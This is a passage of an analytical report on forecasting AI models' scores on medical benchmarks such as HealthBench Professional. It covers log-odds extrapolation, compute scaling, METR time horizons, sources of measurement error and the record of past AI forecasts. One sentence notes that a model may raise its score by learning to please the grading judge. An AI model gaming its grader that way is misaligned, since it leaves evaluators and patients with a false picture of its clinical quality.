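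Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem when several answers are equally good. Suppose a list of criteria has 30 points, 18 for things every physician would want and 12 for matters of taste. A model that earns all 18 and guesses half of the other 12 correctly will score 80%, and knowing more medicine won't raise its score. Such differences in taste may also explain part of the physicians' low score on HealthBench Professional.

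Disagreement among physicians harms training less than it harms scores. If two physicians agree 80% of the time, a right answer earns the reward in about 89% of cases and a wrong one in about 11%. The right answer's advantage is then about 77 percentage points instead of 100, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. More examples can make up for random disagreement, but not for an error that most physicians share, such as ordering too many scans.

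### Do tasks without clear answers lag in other fields?

Research on AI's ability to do AI research is a useful comparison because it includes both tasks that are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on the two. In their own project, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This shows that the agents performed poorly, but finding out whether the gap is growing requires repeated tests with newer models, which the researchers plan to run.

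METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared models over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on checkable ones. One task was to design a new evaluation for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the models' designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

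These findings are compatible, because models can improve at open-ended work while improving faster at work that can be checked automatically. For medicine, METR's results count against the claim that progress stops where automatic checks aren't available, and Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect slower progress in those areas. Neither group tested clinical work, which has more checkable parts than philosophy but slower feedback than programming.

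A lag in medicine could also be hard to detect, because the lack of clear answers that makes clinical judgement hard to train also makes improvement in it hard to measure. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A model that gives sounder advice about a frail patient's medicines may gain few points if the physicians who wrote the criteria disagree. A model may also gain many points by learning to please the judge.

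## Extrapolating from past scores

A forecaster can predict scores without knowing why models improve, by fitting a formula to past results and extending it. The simplest method is to fit a curve to one test's scores over time. Forecasters also predict scores from training computation, derive them from an estimate of a model's general ability, or track how long a task models can complete. All of these methods assume that whatever produced past gains will continue. Researchers have tested them mainly on general knowledge, mathematics and coding, so we know little about how well they work for medicine.

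### Fitting an S-curve to scores over time

This method needs only the models' release dates, their scores on one test and an estimate of the test's ceiling. A straight line through rising scores eventually passes 100%, so forecasters use an S-shaped curve that flattens near the ceiling. The easiest way to fit one is to convert each score into log-odds:

log-odds = ln( s / (c − s) )

Here s is the score and c is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, a score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. If models started at 50% and gained a steady 1 unit of log-odds a year, their scores would rise by 23 percentage points in the first year, 15 in the second and 7 in the third.

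The forecaster keeps only the models that set a record when they came out, converts their scores, fits a straight line against the release dates and extends it. The last step is to turn the result back into a score:

s = c / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The forecast depends heavily on the ceiling, and scores from the lower half of the curve show little about where it is. The method also can't predict a new way of training. A line through the MedQA scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o would have predicted about 89% for December 2024, when o1 scored 96.5%, making about a third of the predicted errors.

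### A worked projection for HealthBench Professional

Three OpenAI models are enough to show the calculation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the release dates for the other two models are approximate. GPT-6 Astra's score is the corrected one.

| Model | Release | Adjusted score | Log-odds (ceiling 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Early March 2026 | 48.1% | −0.076 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Early July 2026 | 60.5% | 0.426 |
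| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | 64.7% | 0.606 |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the log-odds rose by 0.502 in four months, a rate of 1.507 a year. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, they rose by 0.180 in two months, or 1.077 a year. To project one year past September 2026 at the slower recent rate, we add 1.077 to that month's log-odds of 0.606. The result is 1.683, which converts to a score of 84.3%. The faster earlier rate gives 89.2%.

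With a ceiling of 80%, GPT-5.6 Sol's log-odds are ln(60.5 / 19.5), or 1.132, and GPT-6 Astra's are ln(64.7 / 15.3), or 1.442. The recent rate is then 1.858 a year, and the projected score is 77.2%. The table also shows the results of using the uncorrected 63.4%.

| Assumptions | Forecast from 63.4% | Forecast from 64.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rate, ceiling 100% | 78.4% | 84.3% |
| Earlier rate, ceiling 100% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
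| Recent rate, ceiling 80% | 74.4% | 77.2% |

Three data points are too few for a real forecast, and the result depends heavily on choices that the data can't settle. Correcting one score by 1.3 points moved the first forecast by 5.9 points. Any error in GPT-6 Astra's log-odds is multiplied by seven in that forecast, because the projection starts from Astra's score and adds six times the two-month change leading up to it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had come out two weeks earlier, the forecast would be 81%, and two weeks later would make it 89%.

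Measuring the trend over a longer period lowers the forecast. GPT-5 scored 46.2% and came out in August 2025, about 13 months before GPT-6 Astra. Extending the average rate of improvement over those 13 months gives 79% for September 2027. But progress sped up sharply during that period, with nearly all of the gain coming after GPT-5.4.

The same method would have failed in March 2026 because of the change of pace. A line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 would have predicted 49.7% for September, 15 points below GPT-6 Astra's actual score. In July, a line from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have predicted 66.3%, only 1.6 points too high. But the July forecast looked only two months ahead, and it started after the jump.

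The newer model in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* could provide a further check. For a model released in mid-November 2026, the recent rate gives a forecast of about 70% and the earlier rate about 72%. Even a score from exactly the same test and judge would hardly show which rate is more accurate, although their forecasts for September 2027 differ by 5 points.

### Predicting scores from training computation

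Forecasters can also relate scores to training computation instead of dates. They estimate the computation used to train each of many models, fit an S-curve to the models' scores, and read off the score for a planned amount of computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to about 7,000 model versions and six general benchmarks. The method predicts test scores directly, unlike ordinary scaling laws, which predict a model's loss.

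Models that used the same computation in pretraining can score very differently, depending on how developers trained them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a boundary that 98% of models should fall on or below:

boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining computation. The boundary starts at y₀ and can rise by at most L, while a and β determine where it rises and how steeply. For a model pretrained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the boundary is about 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many fields, and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

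To backtest the method, the researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period and compared it with models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the error stayed within 2 percentage points. The error depends on how many models crossed the boundary, not on how far any predicted score was from the real one. Of 500 new models, 490 should fall on or below the boundary. If only 480 do, the error is 2 percentage points, whether the other 20 models beat the boundary by 1 point or by 30.

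On the mathematics problems, new models scored above the boundary more often than expected, so the score achievable with a given amount of computation was rising. The boundary was steadier on tests of knowledge, where models that had only been pretrained already scored close to it. Later training raised scores in mathematics and instruction following much more than it did on knowledge tests.

The backtest was also fairly easy. Each checking period lasted about three months, and the checks included only amounts of computation that the fitting period also covered. The results therefore don't show that the curve can predict the score of a model larger than any before it, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know. A flat line that ignored computation also did reasonably well, with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

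These results suggest that, in medicine, computation should predict examination scores better than it predicts scores on conversations. The developers of Cura 1T raised a model's HealthBench Professional score by 15.9 points through further training alone. A forecast based on pretraining computation would have given the model the same score before and after that training. Forecasters also lack the main input, since most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use.

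### Estimating general ability first

A single test is hard to predict partly because every test has its quirks. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated from smaller models to ones trained with ten times the computation. Its forecasts missed the average score on a large collection of tasks by about 6 points and scores on individual tasks by about 18. Averaging explains much of the difference. If forecasts for 25 tasks each missed by 15 points in random directions, the forecast of the average would miss by about 3.

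Forecasters can use this regularity even to predict scores on a single test. They first predict a model's general ability and then estimate what a model of that ability would score on the test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of general ability. One is the first principal component of several benchmarks, a combination of scores weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. The other is an Elo rating, which rises when users prefer a model's answer to another model's.

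The calculation first uses a straight line to predict the ability of the best models from their release date or training computation, then uses an S-curve to convert that ability into a score on the target test. The researchers fitted the line only to record-setting models but fitted the S-curve to all models, which gave them more data for the conversion.

They backtested six versions on 38 models and six general benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each version to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. The table shows the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

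| How the method reaches the test score | Starting from release date | Starting from computation |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo ratings | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Estimating ability first improved the forecasts in three of the four cases but did badly in the fourth. The researchers warn that these error figures are noisy because few models set records. The best method's typical error of 8.2 points is almost twice the 4.2 points that GPT-6 Astra gained over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional. The method could roughly forecast the trend in scores over several model generations, but not whether the next model will improve.

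Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future scores. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and suggested that this might be too low because their method ignored gains from longer reasoning. The forecast was probably too high, since the best score was about 81% among the 34 models released up to March 2026 that *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected. A miss of 6 points is within the range of error that the backtests would lead us to expect.

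The conversion from general ability to a particular test is also loose. Amin used scores on SWE-bench Verified to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The two had a correlation of 0.72, and the fitted line was:

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

A model that solves 80% of the software tasks should score about 87% on the science questions, but the 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points either way, from 71% to 104%. Fitting the line to log-odds would have kept the predictions below 100%, the highest possible score.

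Health scores may follow general ability even less closely among today's strongest models. OpenAI's launch table includes HealthBench Professional and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines general tests. Of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest index score, 65.7, but ranked fourth on the health test. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.25 across all six models, and it turns negative without Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came last on both. These models are close in ability, so small differences in training or grading can reorder them. The relationship would be stronger across a wider range of models, as it was in Kim and Yoon's analysis.

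Another option is to forecast a medical average directly. Artificial Analysis gives medical knowledge and agentic knowledge work, such as preparing documents, a weight of 25% each in its health index. Long records and tool use get 15% each, and reasoning and avoiding invented answers get 10% each. Such an index should be easier to predict than any one of its parts, but the forecast would be less specific. If a new model gained 20 points on each of knowledge work and tool use and nothing elsewhere, the index would rise by 8 points without any gain in medical knowledge.

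### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Percentages lose their usefulness as a test fills up, so METR measures progress in units of human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR has professionals do a range of tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no successful attempt. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

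P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β is the drop in log-odds each time t doubles. On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. The forecaster can plot h against release dates and extend the trend.

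The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work by itself, since models usually finish much faster than people. It is also imprecise, as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend is more reliable than any one estimate because horizons have grown so much. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and public models had reached up to 27 hours.

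Horizons differ widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used existing benchmarks to compare several fields in 2025. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields. But METR noted that the benchmarks mostly left out the key skills of nursing.

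### Why time horizons are hard to apply to medicine

Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for clinical work. One obstacle is that the time a clinical task takes is a poor measure of its difficulty. A clinic may schedule the same ten minutes for a repeat prescription and for a headache caused by bleeding around the brain. Writing up a long, routine hospital stay can take an hour but require little judgement.

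METR found the same problem with videos. Models did only slightly worse on questions about long videos than short ones, perhaps because the number of steps needed to answer didn't grow with the video's length. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

Suppose a model handles 90% of five-minute consultations correctly and 87% of twenty-minute ones. Its log-odds of success fall from 2.20 to 1.90 over two doublings in length, so β is only about 0.15. Extending that curve to a 50% success rate gives a time horizon of about 100 days for a single consultation. This result is meaningless because length had almost nothing to do with which consultations the model got wrong.

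Many consultations also last between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which the time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty, even for software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly flat across this range. Growth in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

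When care lasts for months or years, it is also unclear what to time. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), based on interviews, describes clinical work that ranges from instant decisions during surgery to managing a patient over years. Treating high blood pressure might take three months but only forty minutes of a doctor's attention. Neither figure measures how hard it is to notice at the last visit that a new medicine has harmed the patient's kidneys. METR's tasks also include no conversations with a person over several turns, though most consultations are conversations of this kind.

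A 50% success rate is also too low for clinical use, since a doctor couldn't delegate prescriptions to a model that got half of them wrong. METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%. Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from models' performance instead of timing people, put the horizon of the best models of late 2025 at about 2 hours for 50% success and 40 minutes for 80%.

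At higher success rates, the answer depends on how we assume models fail. The table compares two formulas for a model with a one-hour horizon. One is METR's curve with β set to 0.6. The other assumes a constant risk of failure each minute, which is the same idea as independent errors at each step.

| Required success rate | METR's curve | Constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
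| 80% | 12 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 98% | 40 seconds | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 52 seconds |

The formulas agree at 50% because both use that point as their starting value. At 99%, one horizon is nearly three times the other, and a test with few tasks can't show which is right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of real forecasts by Mahendrakar, in which the choice of formula likewise barely affected the 50% trend but changed every forecast at high reliability.

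More data could settle the matter, but METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. Google estimates that 2.9% of MedQA's official answers are probably wrong. Even a perfect model would score below 99% on a clinical test with that many faults, so its measured horizon would be zero.

### What breaks a series of medical scores

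Every method here assumes that scores change only because the models do. Medical scores often change for other reasons, and extrapolating from a short series magnifies the resulting error. If a new judge had graded GPT-6 Astra 3 points more generously than the old judge graded GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 67.7%. The forecast for September 2027 based on the recent rate would then have been 93% instead of 84%.

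The length adjustment can reverse the ranking of two models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives adjusted HealthBench Hard scores of 25.3% for KMed-31B and 41.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Undoing the adjustment gives raw scores of roughly 42% for KMed-31B and 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching a series from raw to adjusted scores would therefore turn KMed-31B's small lead into a deficit of 16 points.

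Testers can also combine the same grades in different ways. *InclusionMed* averages the scores first and then sets a negative average to zero, which is the usual practice on HealthBench Professional. Suppose three replies score 80%, 40% and −30%. Their average is 30%, but it would be 40% if the tester had set the −30% to zero first. The same improvement in a model may also produce different slopes on HealthBench Professional, which gives partial credit, and PhysicianBench, which doesn't.

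Reasoning effort also affects scores. Amin compared GPT-5.4 at its standard and highest effort settings and found that the gap between its actual and predicted science scores differed by 7.8 points. The scores in OpenAI's launch table are the highest at any effort setting. A developer can therefore raise its published score by adding a higher setting, without improving the model at the settings people already use.

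Published scores may come from a higher effort setting than most users get. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested capabilities at the highest effort but tested safety, including responses about mental health, at the lowest, because the lowest setting reflects the vast majority of use. A forecast based on maximum-effort scores could be accurate for the test but overestimate the quality of the advice a typical patient receives.

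A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI released versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in both July and August, and the GPT-6 Astra system card warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects published scores, shows one model's score rising by 3.8 points between 26 June and 9 July 2026. A new version, a different test set-up or a correction could have caused this rise, which is almost as large as the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

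The software around a model can matter more than any of this when the task requires tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues gave it a simple set of tools, while the best public system built on the same model scored 62.2%. If a hospital benchmark's early results came from simple software and its later ones from specialised systems, the slope would reflect progress in both models and software.

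Forecasters can correct for some of these changes by rerunning an old model whenever the test changes. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% with the old judge and 63% with a new one. The new judge would have raised its log-odds by 0.106. If a newer model then scored 70% with the new judge, subtracting 0.106 from its log-odds would give 67.7% on the old scale. This correction assumes that the new judge raises both models' log-odds by the same amount, so it is safer to rerun several old models from different developers. Rerunning old models also requires access to them, which developers often withdraw when they release a successor.

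## How past forecasts have fared

In most public forecasts about AI, people combine past trends with their own judgement. We can check these forecasts when they name a quantity and a date. Forecasts of continued gains and forecasts of a plateau should both be judged by how far they were from the result. In mathematics, coding and computer use, forecasts of continued gains have been much more accurate than forecasts of a plateau. In health, there are few forecasts that can be scored, and most of them are about regulators and companies.

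### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the best AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The starting scores below for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified take into account OpenAI's o3, which raised both around when the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
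| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

The median forecasts missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30 points on average, and by more than the median forecast on every test.

Epoch AI used the reasons some respondents gave to look for the causes of two of the misses. On Cybench, some hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected developers to avoid publishing scores that would suggest dangerous hacking abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to rise quickly and saturate at about 90%. The statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues for the same test was too high by a similar amount.

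The respondents weren't typical, since half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A group that expects fast progress will look accurate in a year of fast progress, regardless of its skill. However, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so optimism alone probably doesn't explain the good result.

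The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions. Good data is also scarcer for patients' outcomes than for benchmarks.

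### Who underestimated progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Some of the forecasts came from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests).

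| Forecasters | Todd's verdict | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Among the furthest too slow | $90 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| General public | Among the furthest too slow | 50% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI experts | Better, but too slow | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
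| Company leaders | Slightly too fast | Advances due in six months | Took six to 18 months |
| Todd himself | Too slow | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those seven problems.

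Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%.

These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and coding together, so ten forecasters who failed to foresee those models made roughly the same mistake. Todd also chose which forecasts to examine, and he had argued in 2025 that progress would be fast.

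Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By February 2026, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. A forecast of no progress would still have been much further off.

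The expert panel has also estimated the chance of a plateau, putting an average of 28% on a "slow" scenario in which AI in 2030 is little better than it was in 2025. Panel members' opinions in 2030, rather than a test score, will settle the question.

### A plateau forecast from 2024

In April 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that rapid progress might be ending. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but GPT-4 Turbo, released 13 months after GPT-4, scored only slightly higher. Several other developers had caught up with GPT-4, but none was clearly ahead of it.

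Marcus recognized that scores near the top of a test have little room to rise, so he looked at Connections, a word puzzle on which he thought bright people could score above 90% and models were far below that. The pattern was the same, with a big gain up to GPT-4 and a small one afterwards.

Marcus's argument was reasonable, but his forecast failed within months, when o1 jumped ahead of GPT-4o on MedQA. OpenAI's o3 then scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o on the original HealthBench. Marcus had avoided one mistake by checking for a ceiling, but 13 months was too short to distinguish a pause from a plateau. According to Todd, Marcus later called a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt "pure fantasy", though it anticipated AI's recent progress in mathematics.

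Marcus wrote about language models in general, so o1 counts against his forecast even though it was trained in a new way. He may still have been right about the old way of training. But anyone who forecasts a plateau is also forecasting that developers won't find a better method in time.

Marcus also argued that models still invented facts and made stupid errors, that benchmarks capture little of the real world's complexity, and that language models might never be reliable enough for wide use. In medicine, these claims about reliability have held up better. Harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters in the Kenyan clinics, and a 2025 model's medication reviews were fully correct for fewer than half of the NHS patients.

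Still, we can't score the reliability claim as a success, because he gave no error rate or date. Any remaining mistake would seem to confirm it, even if mistakes had become a hundred times rarer. We could score a version such as "in April 2026, the best model will still give harmful advice in at least 5% of primary care visits", but we would need a study of the best model available on that date.

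### How far the record carries over to health

Nearly all of these forecasts were about tasks that software can check, and developers have concentrated their training on those tasks. Progress on health benchmarks has been less even. A forecast of no change made at the end of 2024 would have been almost exactly right for the best general models on MedQA. One made after o3 would have been within 3 points of GPT-6 Astra's raw score on the original HealthBench. But a forecast of no change made in March 2026 would have been 16.6 points too low on HealthBench Professional by September. One made in May would have been 16 points too low on PhysicianBench by November.

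Someone who forecasts a health score therefore has to judge both how fast AI is improving and how much room the test has left. The general record is a good reason to expect gains on medical tests with plenty of room left, but it gives no reason to expect them on MedQA, which has little.

Forecasters may overestimate how much language models help people. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices with laboratory biology. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with access to models to complete the main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters, who had previously been among those who expected the slowest AI progress,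 came closest, with a median forecast of 16%.

That was one trial with 153 participants, and the work wasn't clinical. But Bean and colleagues similarly found that members of the public did much worse using chatbots than the chatbots did alone. Forecasters can underestimate a model's scores while overestimating its usefulness. Geoffrey Hinton's older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 was also too optimistic, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed.

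### Forecasts about health itself

The forecasting site Good Judgment Open has run questions on MedHELM, Stanford's collection of medical tests. In *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), forecasters had from June to September 2025 to predict which developer would lead the ranking on 30 September. DeepSeek was first both when the question opened and when it closed.

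The drug company Roche posed that question and, in the same period, three others on Good Judgment Open: a 2025 question on cancer diagnostics, one on drugs from Insilico Medicine and one on guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. A fifth question, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, is *Will the FDA have authorized a medical device that incorporates LLM-based functionality*.

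A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of an outcome, and o is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table shows scores for the crowd's final probability of the result that occurred.

| Question | Result | Final probability | Brier score |
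|---|---|---|---|
| Leader on MedHELM, 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek, the leader in June | 87% | 0.0169 |
| First of four companies to win approval for a new AI cancer diagnostic, June to September 2025 | None of the four | 88% | 0.0144 |
| Insilico's AI-identified drugs in phase III trials by 30 September 2025 | Zero | 95% | 0.0025 |
| New FDA guidance on validating AI for trial data by 30 September 2025 | None | 96% | 0.0016 |
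| FDA authorisation of a device that uses a language model by 31 March 2026 | None | 99% | 0.0001 |

These scores are excellent, but nothing changed in any of the five cases. Someone who always gave a 100% chance of no change would have scored a perfect 0 without knowing anything about medicine or AI. The probabilities are also the last ones before each question closed, when little time was left for anything to change. The crowd was right to expect no change over a few months, but that isn't evidence that models have stopped improving.

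The outcome of the MedHELM question depended partly on how often Stanford updates its ranking. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but DeepSeek still led at the end of September. By February 2026, GPT-5 was first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* describes item-level data for only 13 models. MedHELM also ranks models by win rate, which depends on the other models in the comparison, so the difference between DeepSeek R1's 0.663 in June 2025 and GPT-5's 0.703 in February 2026 doesn't measure how much the best model improved.

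Good Judgment Open's 2026 version of the MedHELM question has the same weakness. On its opening day in February, the crowd gave OpenAI an 82% chance of leading at the end of May. OpenAI already held the top two places, so even a correct forecast would mostly have reflected the ranking at the time.

Questions about regulation are also a poor guide to what models can do. In 2026 the FDA was still asking for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, so a capable model could have gone unauthorised because the rules weren't ready. Only 17 people forecast Metaculus' *When will the US FDA authorize 1,000 AI/ML-enabled medical devices?* (2023), and their median date was June 2025. The question counts AI devices of every kind, and none of the more than 950 that the FDA had authorised used a language model when the RAND question opened.

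Most of the expert panel's health forecasts are far from being resolved. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. Forecasters who expected a low share pointed out that approval often takes more than ten years, which better models may not shorten much.

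In the summer of 2026, the panel forecast how many people tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill in 2050. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives median expert forecasts of 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Only one of those conditions can come true, so nobody will be able to score both forecasts or check the difference between them. Many panel members doubted that new treatments would matter most in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high.

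Crowds have a fairly good forecasting record elsewhere, so the main problem is a lack of good questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some important areas. AI could now supply many more forecasts cheaply. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

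### A question about a medical benchmark

"Will a model score 80% on HealthBench by 2027?" is a bad question because the answer depends on whose test we use. GPT-5.2 has already passed 80% in the *Nature Medicine* study covered in Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026), but the much newer GPT-6 Astra is far below 80% in OpenAI's own results. A usable question has to specify in advance whose test counts.

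| Detail | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | Will at least one eligible model score 80.0% or more on HealthBench Professional? |
| Eligible models | One each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on general sale by 30 September 2027 and chosen before testing |
| Version | The 525 conversations and their criteria as they stood on 5 December 2026 |
| Scoring | Average of three complete runs, with OpenAI's 2026 length adjustment |
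| Judge | The GPT-5.4 version and grading instructions that OpenAI used in 2026 |
| Effort | The highest setting on sale |
| Tools | None, including web search |
| Initial check | GPT-6 Astra must score between 62.7% and 66.7% in the same set-up, or the question is void |
| Source | Scores, answers and judge's decisions that the organisers publish by 31 October 2027 |

The rough projections for September 2027 were below the 80% threshold with a ceiling of 80% (77%) and above it with a ceiling of 100% (84% or 89%). A score well above 80% would show that the lower ceiling was wrong. A score below 80% would be harder to interpret, because progress could have slowed for other reasons.

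Limiting the number of models matters because the more models are tested, the more likely it is that one scores high by luck. Suppose ten models would each average 72% over many tests, and chance moves any one score by about 2 points. Each model has a 7% chance of reaching 75%, but the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters raised this objection to a contest in which new AI systems repeatedly try to beat a fixed human score.

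The judge, GPT-5.4, is the weakest part of the design because OpenAI could withdraw it before the test. A downloadable judge would avoid that risk, but its scores wouldn't be comparable with OpenAI's earlier ones unless the organisers regraded old answers. The organisers should also publish their software, as UK Government BEIS did for the original HealthBench, so that others can repeat the test.

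### A question about patients

A question about clinical outcomes could be whether people aged 75 or over who take at least ten medicines will have fewer unplanned hospital admissions within 90 days if their doctors use a language model to review their prescriptions.

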